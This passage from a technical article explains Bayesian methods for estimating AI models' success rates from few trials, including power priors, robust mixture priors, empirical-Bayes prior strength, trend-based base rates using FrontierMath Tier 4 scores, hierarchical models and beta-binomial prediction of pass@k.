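and a₀ is κ/n₀. With p(1 − p) = 0.21, April's ten attempts are worth 6.8 trials if the newer checkpoint's success rate differs by 10 points, 3.4 if it differs by 20 and 1.9 if it differs by 30. The May estimates (leaving out the uniform starting prior) are then 48%, 52% and 55%.

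Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives nearly the same rule using a different measure of error, log-loss. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so it is very high for confident mistakes. For small changes in the success rate, Reznik's formula for the best weight reduces to the one above. It also puts the same kind of limit on how much old data can count. If the old success rate was 30% and the new one is 50%, then 50 old trials are worth 5.4 new ones, 1,000 are worth 6.0, and no number is worth more than 6.1.

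Reznik also calculated how much a wrong weight increases the loss. With 1,000 old trials from that example and 4,096 new ones, the best weight gives a total excess loss of 3.2 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms), and full weight gives 67. Using no old trials would give about 3.9 by the standard approximation, so in this case the old trials save less than one nat at the best weight and add more than sixty at full weight. Doubling the best weight adds only 0.15 nats, and Reznik concludes that a rough estimate of the change in success rate is good enough. As with squared error, too much weight is worse than too little. By the same formula, a weight ten times too large adds 3.3 nats, and one ten times too small adds 0.7.

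Reznik's analysis implies that discounting all the old trials beats using a few of them at full weight, because the full set gives a more precise estimate of the old success rate. It also implies that the best weight stays essentially constant as new trials arrive, except for a brief effect from the starting prior. This is consistent with the squared-error formula, which doesn't contain n. Both results assume that the success rate changed once and then stayed constant. The formula also requires the size of that change, which a new model's evaluator usually doesn't know.

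### A prior that gives way when the data disagree

With a fixed κ, the base rate's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance from the observed rate, so the pull is strongest when the base rate is most likely to be wrong. *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) introduces a prior for clinical studies that mixes an informative prior, built from earlier studies, with a vague one. If the new results don't fit the informative part, most of the weight moves to the vague part, and the earlier studies have less influence on the estimate.

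Suppose an evaluator gives half the weight to Beta(5, 45), which has a base rate of 0.1 and κ = 50, and half to the uniform prior. Each part gives some probability to the count that the trials produced, which the beta-binomial distribution supplies. Write A for the probability under the informative part, U for the probability under the uniform part, and w for the starting weight on the informative part. By Bayes' rule its new weight is

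w · A/[w · A + (1 − w) · U]

With ten trials, U is 1/11, or 9.1%, for every count. After one success in ten, A is 35%, so the informative part's weight rises from 50% to 80%. After six successes, A is 0.07%, so the weight falls from 50% to below 1%. Each part updates separately in the usual way, and the final estimate averages their estimates using the new weights.

| Result | Weight on Beta(5, 45) | Estimate from the mixture | From Beta(5, 45) alone | From the uniform prior alone |
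|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 80% | 11% | 10% | 17% |
| 3/10 | 42% | 25% | 13% | 33% |
| 6/10 | 0.7% | 58% | 18% | 58% |

After one success, the evaluator gets most of the benefit of a prior worth fifty trials, but after six successes, the estimate is almost the same as it would be without that prior.

In the middle row, three successes in ten don't clearly fit either part, so the estimate of 25% is a compromise between a narrow distribution around 13% and a broad one around 33%. It also depends heavily on the starting weight. Putting 90% on the informative part gives 16%, and putting 10% on it gives 32%. After six successes the starting weight matters much less, and even 90% on the informative part gives 56%. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes the vague part's starting weight as the probability that the old data conflict with the new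 study. For an AI evaluator, that is the chance that a new model doesn't follow the pattern of its predecessors, and it should be fairly high for a major release.

A power prior with a fixed a₀ keeps the strength the evaluator chose, even when the new results conflict with the old. However, *From priors to performance* (2026) points out that a power prior can discount each old data set separately, while the mixture's weight applies to all the historical data together. An evaluator with results from several earlier models could give the most recent model's results the largest a₀. The evaluator could also combine the methods by using a power prior as the informative part of a mixture.

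Borrowing from old data involves a trade-off with either method. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* argues that if an evaluator is testing whether p exceeds a safety threshold and requires a false-alarm rate of at most 5% whatever the true value of p, old data typically can't increase the chance of detecting a real breach. Borrowing helps when the old data are a good guide to p, but the 5% limit must also hold when they aren't.

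### FrontierMath Tier 4

AI benchmarks can change much faster than the treatments for which statisticians developed these methods. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and consists of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI score was about 5%, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. By May 2026 the best score was 48%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%). Later that month, henry reports, the model also solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

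Some of that rise came from a change in the benchmark, because the September score used a corrected set of problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the 12 June update addressed errors in 42% of them. For Tier 4, the reference site systems-analysis.ru counts 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, leaving 43, and warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

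The errors could have changed the base rate a lot. If no model could get credit for any of those 19 problems in their original form, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old set, and May's 48% would have meant solving about 77% of the sound problems. This is the extreme case, because a problem can contain an error and still have the right recorded answer. Smaller corrections had already changed scores before the big update. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that after fixing one faulty problem statement, Epoch re-ran every model that had scored above 10%, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem, which counts for two percentage points in a set of about 50.

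A base rate for single attempts also has to come from single attempts, because counting problems solved in any of several attempts can give a higher rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight problems (17%) at least once.

### Taking the base rate from a trend

When scores rise this quickly, an average of past results is out of date before anyone uses it. The alternative is to set m to the value the trend predicts for the new model's release date.

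A forecast from a trend depends on the scale used to fit it. A straight line through 5% in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026 rises 4.3 points a month, predicts 65% for September 2026 and passes 100% in 2027. A straight line in the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), always keeps the predicted rate between 0 and 100%. On that scale the score rose from −2.94 to −0.08, or 0.29 a month, and four more months at that pace give 74%. Removing the 19 faulty problems, on the extreme assumption that nobody could score on them, changes the July and May scores to 8% and 77%, and the log-odds line then predicts 94% for September.

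To compare these base rates, suppose the new model's true success rate is 97.6% and it solves ten out of ten randomly chosen problems. The last column uses an equal mixture of the κ = 10 prior and the uniform prior.

| Source of the base rate | m | Miss in points | Best κ | Estimate with κ = 10 | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at launch, July 2025 | 5% | 93 | 0.03 | 53% | 92% |
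| Score in May 2026 | 48% | 50 | 0.1 | 74% | 90% |
| Trend in the original scores | 74% | 23 | 0.4 | 87% | 89% |
| Trend without the faulty problems | 94% | 4 | 15 | 97% | 96% |

Even the four-month-old score deserves only a tenth of a trial's weight. The trend does better, and most of its remaining error disappears once the faulty problems are removed. An evaluator working in May could not have corrected for those problems precisely, but Epoch AI's notice that month was reason enough to distrust the 48%. The mixture gives a reasonable estimate whichever base rate the evaluator starts from, and adds only one point of error when the base rate is nearly right.

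Using a trend assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace, and that the test, the number of attempts and the scoring will stay the same. The choice of scale is another assumption, which changes the estimate by nine points in this example. Using the trend also assumes that the new model belongs to the series. The FrontierMath figures are the best scores at each date, so they overstate the base rate for a typical new model or a cheaper version of a leading one.

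A broader trend covers more data but may not fit the task. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra leads it with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. Taking the base rate for a coding task from the overall index would favour the wrong model.

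The prior strength for a trend-based rate should reflect how far such predictions usually miss. Two scores aren't enough to estimate that, because a line through two points always fits them perfectly. The evaluator would have to predict each earlier release's score from the ones before it and compare the predictions with the results. Without that record, a trend-based rate should get the weight of one or two trials, or be part of a mixture prior that also gives substantial weight to a uniform distribution.

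## Estimating prior strength from the spread across tasks

An evaluator can estimate how far a model's success rate on a new task is likely to be from the base rate by looking at how much its success rate varies across related tasks. The closer together those rates are, the more trials their average should count for when used as a prior. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the prior comes from data rather than judgement.

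The simplest version starts with the model's success rates on several related tasks. Their mean is the base rate, m. Their variance, after subtracting the part that comes from luck in the trials, is τ², the variance of the true success rates. The prior strength is then

κ = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1

which is the earlier formula for κ with the spread across tasks in place of the typical miss.

The table applies it to two invented sets of six tasks, each measured with so many trials that luck hardly matters. The last column gives the estimated success rate for a seventh task after six successes in ten trials, the same result the May checkpoint got on The Last Ones.

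| Set | Success rates | m | τ² | κ | Seventh task after 6/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.059 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Clustered | 0.22, 0.26, 0.28, 0.32, 0.34, 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.0034 | 62 | 0.34 |

Both sets have the same average, so an evaluator who knew only the base rate of 0.30 would have no way to choose between 0.54 and 0.34. (The variances divide by five, not six, because the mean comes from the same six rates.)

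Some methods take only the prior's mean from the data. *DIAG* (Chen, Tian et al., 2026) describes a system that writes practice mathematics problems for a language model. The system estimates how often each topic yields a useful problem, one that the model solves on some attempts but not others. It uses the same shrinkage formula as here, with the average over all topics as the base rate. The paper calls this empirical Bayes, but its formula leaves κ as a free positive number. Unless κ also comes from the spread across topics, the data determine the prior's mean but not its strength.

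### Subtracting the luck in the trials

Observed success rates vary more than true ones. With n trials on each task, the variance of the observed rates, V, is on average

V = τ² + [m(1 − m) − τ²]/n

and solving for τ² gives

τ² = [n · V − m(1 − m)]/(n − 1)

Skipping this correction makes κ too small. If several tasks had the same true success rate, κ should be infinite. But ten trials on each task would still produce scattered results, and the uncorrected formula would give a κ of about 9.

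If the rates in the scattered set came from 20 trials each, the correction would raise κ only from 2.6 to 3.1. In the clustered set, however, even 50 trials per task would produce a variance of about 0.0042 by chance alone. That is more than the 0.0034 observed, so the estimate of τ² would be negative. The usual remedy is to set τ² to zero, which makes κ infinite, and the evaluator would then estimate the seventh task at 0.30 regardless of the results of its ten trials. Even with 100 trials per task, the correction would raise κ from 62 to about 160. A large κ is much harder to estimate than a small κ because it depends on a small difference between two small variances.

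One attempt per task gives no information about κ, because the total looks the same whether the tasks' success rates are equal or spread out. To estimate κ, an evaluator has to repeat at least some tasks.

### Maximum likelihood and the full hierarchical model

Most evaluations have different numbers of trials on different tasks, which the variance formula doesn't handle well. Marginal maximum likelihood does. Multiplying the beta-binomial probabilities of the tasks' results, with s_j successes in n_j trials on task j, gives

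L(m, κ) = ∏ C(n_j, s_j) · B(s_j + κm, n_j − s_j + κ(1 − m)) / B(κm, κ(1 − m))

and the method picks the m and κ that make this product largest.

For the scattered set with 20 trials per task, the best-fitting κ is 4.9, compared with 3.1 from the variance formula. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the standard 95% likelihood interval from the six results runs from just over 1 to about 20. As κ increases across that range, the estimate for the seventh task falls from 0.57 to 0.40. For the clustered set with 50 trials per task, the best-fitting κ is again infinite, but the interval includes everything above about 26.

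A full hierarchical model, like the one Bowyer and colleagues used for grouped questions, accounts for this uncertainty by also putting a prior on κ, called a hyperprior. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from AISI for models of this kind. In its beta-binomial model, the hyperprior is a gamma distribution with a mean of 10 and 95% of its probability below 30. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) instead puts separate exponential priors on α and β, the prior's imaginary successes and failures. It gives each exponential prior a mean of 10,000 to allow a wide range of values.

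The table shows how these choices affect the results for the two invented sets. For the hierarchical models, κ is the posterior median, and the figures are approximate.

| Method | Scattered set, 20 trials per task: κ | Seventh task after 6/10 | Clustered set, 50 trials per task: κ | Seventh task after 6/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance formula | 3.1 | 0.53 | infinite | 0.30 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4.9 | 0.50 | infinite | 0.30 |
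| Gamma hyperprior, mean 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Exponential hyperpriors, mean 10,000 | over 1,000 | 0.30 | over 1,000 | 0.30 |

The bottom row shows that a hyperprior can look vague but strongly favor large κ. Its two exponential priors, each with a mean of 10,000, put more than 99% of their probability on κ above 1,000. Six tasks with 20 trials each don't provide enough data to overcome that, so the model would estimate every task's success rate at about 30%, even though the observed rates range from 5% to 70%.

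The same hyperprior did no visible harm on the benchmark that Longjohn and colleagues analysed. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark has 19 image tasks with between 711 and 73,728 test items each, so the prior has little influence on any task. The hierarchical model gave an average accuracy of 68.0% for the leading model, with an interval from 67.7% to 68.2%. Resampling the test items gave the same average and an interval from 67.8% to 68.1%. Both are 83.4% intervals, which the paper uses so that readers can compare models by checking whether their intervals overlap. A hyperprior that has worked on a large benchmark can therefore be a bad choice for a small one.

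### When there are only a few tasks

Evaluations of difficult abilities often have fewer than six comparable tasks. For example, the May checkpoint finished one of AISI's two simulated networks in 6 of ten attempts and the other in 3 of ten. The variance formula gives κ = 10, but a κ of 1 also fits these counts. So does an infinite κ, because two tasks with identical success rates would often produce counts this far apart. With so few tasks, the hyperprior largely determines the estimate of κ.

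The first worked example in *HiBayES* has the same weakness, though its large dataset hides it. The example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in two domains, coding and reasoning. It models differences between domains on the log-odds scale, with a hyperprior under which their standard deviation is around 0.1. Near a success rate of 50%, that is a spread of 2.5 percentage points, or a κ of about 400. Claude scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and the estimates stayed at those values because there were 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. With ten questions in each domain, the hyperprior would have pulled the estimates almost together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and describe priors like these as mildly informative. They also recommend simulating results from a prior before using it, which would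 show how little difference between domains this one implies.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods, including a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning effort helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. This stability is useful to an evaluator with a small budget, but it is not enough to justify a hyperprior, because a strong prior makes estimates stable even when it is wrong.

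Longjohn and colleagues unintentionally show that a prior can determine the result of a comparison. They simulate two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both models have a true accuracy of 50% on every task, except that model B's is 52.5% on the smallest. B gets 115 of that task's 200 questions right and A gets 100, and they tie on the other two tasks. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero. The Bayesian interval, which uses priors worth about 4,000 questions per task, excludes zero, and the paper presents this as the correct conclusion.

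But those priors are centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so they assume that B is better. With them, B's estimated lead is 1.3 percentage points, and it would still have been 1.2 points if B had also got 100 questions right. With both priors centred on 50%, the actual results would give a lead of only 0.1 points, far too small to tell the models apart.

A more careful example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which tested whether language models help beginners with five biology tasks. Its researchers fitted models that treated the tasks separately and models that partly pooled them, and chose a pooled model after testing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. This test can show whether pooling helps at all, but five tasks are too few to determine how much to pool. An evaluator with so few tasks should report the estimate under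 two or three different hyperpriors. If the estimates lead to different decisions, the evaluation needs more tasks.

### Which tasks belong together

Using other tasks to set a prior for a new one assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher success rate on one task than on another. The tasks can differ in difficulty, as long as nobody knows in advance which are harder. If the new task has 32 steps and the others have three, they are not exchangeable, and a κ calculated from the short tasks is too large for the long one.

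One solution is to divide the tasks into more similar groups, but the division can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the benchmark's designers had labelled the three tasks with the lowest success rates in the scattered set as hard and the other three as easy. The hard tasks then have a mean of 0.12 and a κ of 17, and the easy ones a mean of 0.48 and a κ of 5. After six successes in ten, the estimate for the seventh task is 0.30 if it is labelled hard and 0.56 if it is labelled easy, compared with 0.54 when all six tasks form one group.

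Both groups have a higher κ than the undivided set, because similar tasks have similar success rates. But each κ is estimated from only three tasks, so the estimates are even less certain than before. A regression model avoids some of this added uncertainty. The beta-binomial model in *HiBayES* predicts each success rate from the AI model, the difficulty level, the amount of reasoning and the task, and uses the beta distribution only for the remaining variation. The tasks need to be exchangeable only after allowing for those differences.

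Whoever runs the evaluation usually chooses the reference class, the group of tasks that supplies the prior. The results can't show which choice is right, and the evaluator may have a stake in the outcome. A developer who wanted a low estimate of a dangerous ability could compare the new task with tasks that models solve at similarly low rates, which would produce both a low base rate and a large κ. The best protection is to publish the reference class and the rule for setting κ before running the new trials.

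Benchmark designers also choose which tasks to include. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) treat tasks as independent draws from one population, but note that this is a modelling assumption and that designers may not have chosen tasks that way. More attempts at the same tasks can't correct an unrepresentative selection. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about their own analysis of 22 benchmarks. Their results extend to new tasks built and graded like the old ones, but that doesn't make a benchmark representative of real-world uses.

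### What another attempt at the same task is worth

The κ that measures the spread across tasks also determines how much an evaluator learns from repeating them. Take two attempts at one randomly chosen task. Given the task's success rate, the attempts are independent. But when the evaluator doesn't know that rate, a success on the first attempt suggests an easier task and makes a success on the second more likely. The covariance between them is τ², and each attempt has variance m(1 − m), so their correlation is

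τ²/[m(1 − m)] = 1/(κ + 1)

With κ = 2.6 the correlation is 0.28, and with κ = 62 it is 0.016.

For J tasks with k attempts each, the benchmark average is as precise as it would be with this many independent trials, each on a new task:

J · k / [1 + (k − 1)/(κ + 1)]

Ten tasks with five attempts each give 50 results. These carry about as much information about the average success rate as 24 independent trials when κ = 2.6, and as 47 when κ = 62.

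As k grows, the equivalent number of independent trials approaches J(κ + 1). Ten tasks from the scattered set can never be worth more than 36 independent trials, however often the model repeats them. Fifty tasks with one attempt each would be worth the full 50 but give no information about κ. Twenty-five tasks with two attempts each are a reasonable compromise, because they are worth 39 independent trials and allow an estimate of κ.

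These figures apply to predicting performance on further tasks of the same kind. If an evaluator only wants to know how well a model does on those ten tasks, more attempts keep making the estimate more precise.

Milletarì and Kundu show how much an evaluator can underestimate the standard error by ignoring the correlation between attempts at the same task. They simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success rates drawn from the uniform distribution, which has κ = 2. The average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but accounting for which attempts shared a task gave 7.3 points. The 400 attempts provided only about as much information as 47 independent ones. When they extended the simulation to 100 attempts per task, the naive standard error kept shrinking, while the correct one was still limited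 by having only 20 tasks.

An evaluator can also allow for this correlation without a prior. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a hierarchical bootstrap for AI systems that operate computer applications. The bootstrap resamples scenarios within each application, then runs within each scenario, so the interval reflects differences in scenario difficulty as well as chance.

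The same limit applies to anything that a group of results has in common. Hardy and colleagues studied scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Nine of their benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds each. They found that without more scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking, measured from 0 to 1, by at most 0.097. They also warn that a hierarchical prior will produce estimates for comparisons with little data, but can't make up for missing links between sets of results.

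### Prior strength on agent benchmarks

On benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools, success rates tend to vary widely across tasks. Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 such tasks, with ten attempts per task and 11,650 results in total. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta distribution has this shape, with peaks at 0 and 1, when κm and κ(1 − m) are both below 1. This is always true when κ is below 1 and never true when κ is 2 or more.

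They compared how well a beta-binomial model and an ordinary binomial model of these results would predict new data. The beta-binomial model did clearly better, and they recommend it for agent evaluations. The binomial model also allowed tasks to differ, but its prior implied fairly modest differences, equivalent to a κ of around 15 near a success rate of one half. The result is therefore good evidence that success rates on GAIA are more spread out than that. It does not give a value for κ on the benchmark as a whole, because the beta distribution covers only the variation left after allowing for difficulty, reasoning effort and the other predictors.

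Milletarì and Kundu's results can also be used to calculate κ for Thinkingbox, a benchmark that tests agents in five simulated business settings with about 100 tasks each. In banking support, the original version of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 47.9% of attempts, with a standard error of 3.0 percentage points over 104 tasks. Squaring the standard error and multiplying by the number of tasks gives a variance of 0.094 in observed success rates across tasks. The paper reports the chance of success within 20 attempts, so each task must have had at least 20. Subtracting the variance due to chance in those attempts gives a κ of just under 2. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for retail, where the success rate was 64%, and between 1 and 1.7 for the other three settings.

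Even when an evaluator knows the average over about 100 tasks in the same business setting quite precisely, that average counts for fewer than two trials as a base rate for one new task. If the model fails its first two attempts at a new task, the estimate drops from 48% to 23% in banking support, and from 64% to 11% in retail. The low κ also limits how much an evaluator can learn by repeating tasks. However many attempts the model made at the 98 retail tasks, they would not give a more precise estimate of its average on such tasks than about 140 independent trials would.

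## Predicting many attempts from a few

A system that rarely succeeds on the first attempt may still succeed if someone can afford to run it a hundred times. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. For a task with success rate p, it equals

1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its tasks. A task with a 2% success rate has a pass@100 of 87%.

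The formula assumes attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover systems that learn from failed attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct before anyone selects an answer, which leaves out the problem of recognising the correct one.

pass@k can tell a different story from the average success rate. Milletarì and Kundu compared the Qwen model from the previous section with a version that had received extra training by reinforcement learning. The extra training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points in the five business settings. But the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. The training probably made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without adding many new ones.

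### Estimating pass@k directly

With s successes in n attempts at a task, the standard unbiased estimator of pass@k is

1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

This is the share of all groups of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain at least one success. The April checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts make 252 groups of five, and 21 of those contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the formula for pass@k instead gives 83%. This plug-in estimate is too low on average, because underestimating the success rate lowers the pass@k estimate by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

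The unbiased estimator needs at least k attempts at each task, since otherwise there are no groups of k to count. No other estimator is unbiased with fewer than k attempts either. The expected value of any estimate from n attempts is a polynomial of degree at most n in the success rate p, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p when n is less than k.

When n equals k, the estimate for a single task can only be 0 or 100%. The April result gives a pass@10 of 100%, compared with 84% from the earlier posterior with an invented base rate of 0.1 and κ = 10. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise, but Hariri and colleagues criticise pass@k for producing unstable model rankings when trials are few.

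### Predicting pass@k from a beta distribution

To predict beyond n attempts, an evaluator has to assume something about how success rates vary across tasks. Suppose they follow a beta distribution with α = κm and β = κ(1 − m). The chance that all k attempts at a random task fail is then the average of (1 − p)^k over that distribution. Multiplying the beta density by (1 − p)^k only adds k to the exponent of 1 − p, so the integral is another beta function:

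pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

The ratio can also be written as a product:

[β/κ] · [(β + 1)/(κ + 1)] · … · [(β + k − 1)/(κ + k − 1)]

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. When κ is small, a few failures are strong evidence that the task is hard, so later attempts add little to the chance of at least one success.

The prediction depends heavily on κ even when the average success rate is known exactly. All three rows of this table have an average success rate of 0.1.

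| Success rates across tasks | Tasks with a rate below 0.1% | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | none | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| κ = 10 | 0.9% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| κ = 1 | 49% | 26% | 41% | 53% |

With κ = 1, nearly half the tasks have success rates below one in a thousand, and a hundred attempts rarely solve them. For a large number of attempts k, the share of unsolved tasks falls in proportion to k^(−κm). Doubling the number of attempts therefore halves the unsolved share when κ = 10, but reduces it by only 7% when κ = 1. Solving 92% of the tasks takes a hundred attempts per task with κ = 10, but would take about 35 billion with κ = 1.

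For a fixed average success rate, reliability falls as κ rises. It is usually measured by pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which equals B(α + k, β)/B(α, β). With an average success rate of 0.9, pass^100 is 59% at κ = 1 and 8% at κ = 10, because a small κ means that many tasks almost never fail.

To make a prediction for a single task, the evaluator can first update the beta distribution with that task's results. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this after fitting a separate distribution to each model's results on 57 problems. After ten straight failures on a task, the predicted pass@100 would be 84% under the κ = 10 distribution in the table, but 21% under the κ = 1 distribution.

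### Comparison with 10,000 attempts per problem

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They used benchmarks for which earlier researchers had recorded 10,000 attempts at each problem, including MATH (competition mathematics) and Code Contests (competitive programming).

A common alternative is to estimate pass@k directly for small k and then extend a straight line fitted to log(pass@k) against log k. Kazdan and colleagues identify several faults in this regression. It treats the points as independent and equally noisy, although they all come from the same attempts and their noise varies with k. With ten attempts at a task whose success rate is 10%, the standard deviation is 9 percentage points for the estimate of pass@1 and 48 for pass@10. Some benchmarks may not follow a straight line on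 this scale, and others may follow one only at values of k larger than is practical to test. The regression also often predicted pass rates above 100%, because the line has no upper limit.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial distribution to the counts by maximum likelihood and calculate pass@k from the fitted α and β. They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. Easy problems soon stop getting attempts they don't need, since success rates of 25% and 75% give almost the same pass@1,000. The uneven numbers of attempts don't bias the fit, because the allocation rule uses only results already in the data.

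They support this rule with a calculation for a simpler estimator. If the success rates were known, the best number of attempts at each problem would be proportional to

√[p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)]

which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For pass@1,000, most of the effort should therefore go to problems with success rates of around one in 2,000.

In the main comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts in total, or about 50 to 100 per problem. On MATH and Code Contests, the new method's predictions were closest to the results from 10,000 attempts per problem. An older method that sorts success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution consistently underestimated the results at large k.

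The improvement seems to come mainly from the beta-binomial fit. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not easily isolate the benefit of the allocation rule on the real benchmarks. In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts, the typical error for pass@1,000 was 0.4 percentage points with equal allocation and 0.2 with their rule. The binning method's errors were 17 and 5 points, respectively. However, the simulation drew success rates from the uniform distribution, which is itself a beta distribution, so it did not test what happens when the beta assumption is wrong. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed shape is wrong, the prediction may not reach the true value even with unlimited attempts.

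### Five or ten attempts per task

Many evaluators can't run even 50 attempts per task. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) studied smaller numbers of attempts using 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts at every task. They estimated several metrics from random subsets of the attempts and compared the results with direct estimates from all 80.

Their method can fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions, which allows for separate clusters of easy and hard tasks. This resembles the mixture prior for a single success rate, except that the data determine every part of it. The number of distributions was selected using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances better fit against extra parameters. In 95% of cases, the result was a single beta distribution, so most of the results test the ordinary beta-binomial model.

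The table shows the average pass@60 error in percentage points. "Trace" and "Math" are collections of mathematics competitions, and "GPQA" is a large set of graduate-level questions.

| Attempts per task | Method | Trace (30 tasks per benchmark) | Math (30 to 53 tasks) | GPQA (3,600 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plug-in | 12.3 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| 5 | Fitted beta | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | Plug-in | 8.0 | 5.9 | 11.7 |
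| 10 | Fitted beta | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 60 | Plug-in | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 60 | Fitted beta | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 60 | Direct (unbiased) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With five attempts, the fitted distribution reduced the error by more than half on the small benchmarks and by about 90% on the large one. It also improved predictions of pass^60, but these remained poor on Math, where the error fell from 23 points to 10. The median combination needed 15 attempts per task with the fitted distribution, and 35 with the plug-in method, to get within 3 points at k = 60. This error is averaged over pass^60 and a summary of pass@k at every horizon up to 60.

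Once the number of attempts reaches k, direct estimates are more accurate in all three collections. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct estimates in that case, and the beta model when k is larger than the number of attempts. The comparison is somewhat biased towards direct estimates, because 60 of the 80 attempts in the reference are also used in the estimate. But direct estimates also have a real advantage, because they assume no shape for the distribution of success rates.

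The fitted distribution can also be used to compute confidence intervals. Bowyer and colleagues found it unclear how to construct a frequentist interval for a benchmark's pass@k and suggested a hierarchical Bayesian model instead. Tironi and colleagues derive an approximate interval from the uncertainty in the fitted parameters. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 tasks, five attempts per task gave intervals averaging 25 points wide for pass@60 and 30 points wide for pass^60. For all 20 models, both intervals contained the 80-attempt reference. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the intervals also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, whereas the reference used the same 30 tasks.

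For one model on GPQA, the interval was only 2.7 points wide on average. More tasks make the interval narrower if the beta distribution has the right shape, but the interval does not account for error from a wrong shape.

### Impossible tasks and very hard ones

The prior's shape matters most near a success rate of zero, where a few attempts provide very little information. A system that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts will fail ten times in a row 99% of the time, and a system that can never do the task will fail every time, so ten failures barely help distinguish the two. Over a thousand attempts, however, the first system has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while the second has no chance.

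The 95% upper bound from a run of failures has the same problem. If p were at that bound, another run of the same length would have a 95% chance of at least one success. So even after a system fails a task a hundred times, the bound doesn't exclude a 95% chance that it succeeds at least once in the next hundred.

Testing more tasks doesn't solve this. Suppose an evaluator makes two attempts at each task, and the results fit the κ = 10 distribution with a mean of 0.1. They would fit equally well if 45% of tasks were impossible and the other 55% each had a success rate of 18%. The two distributions have the same mean and variance, which are all an evaluator can estimate from two attempts per task, however many tasks are tested. But pass@100 is 92% for the first distribution and 55% for the second.

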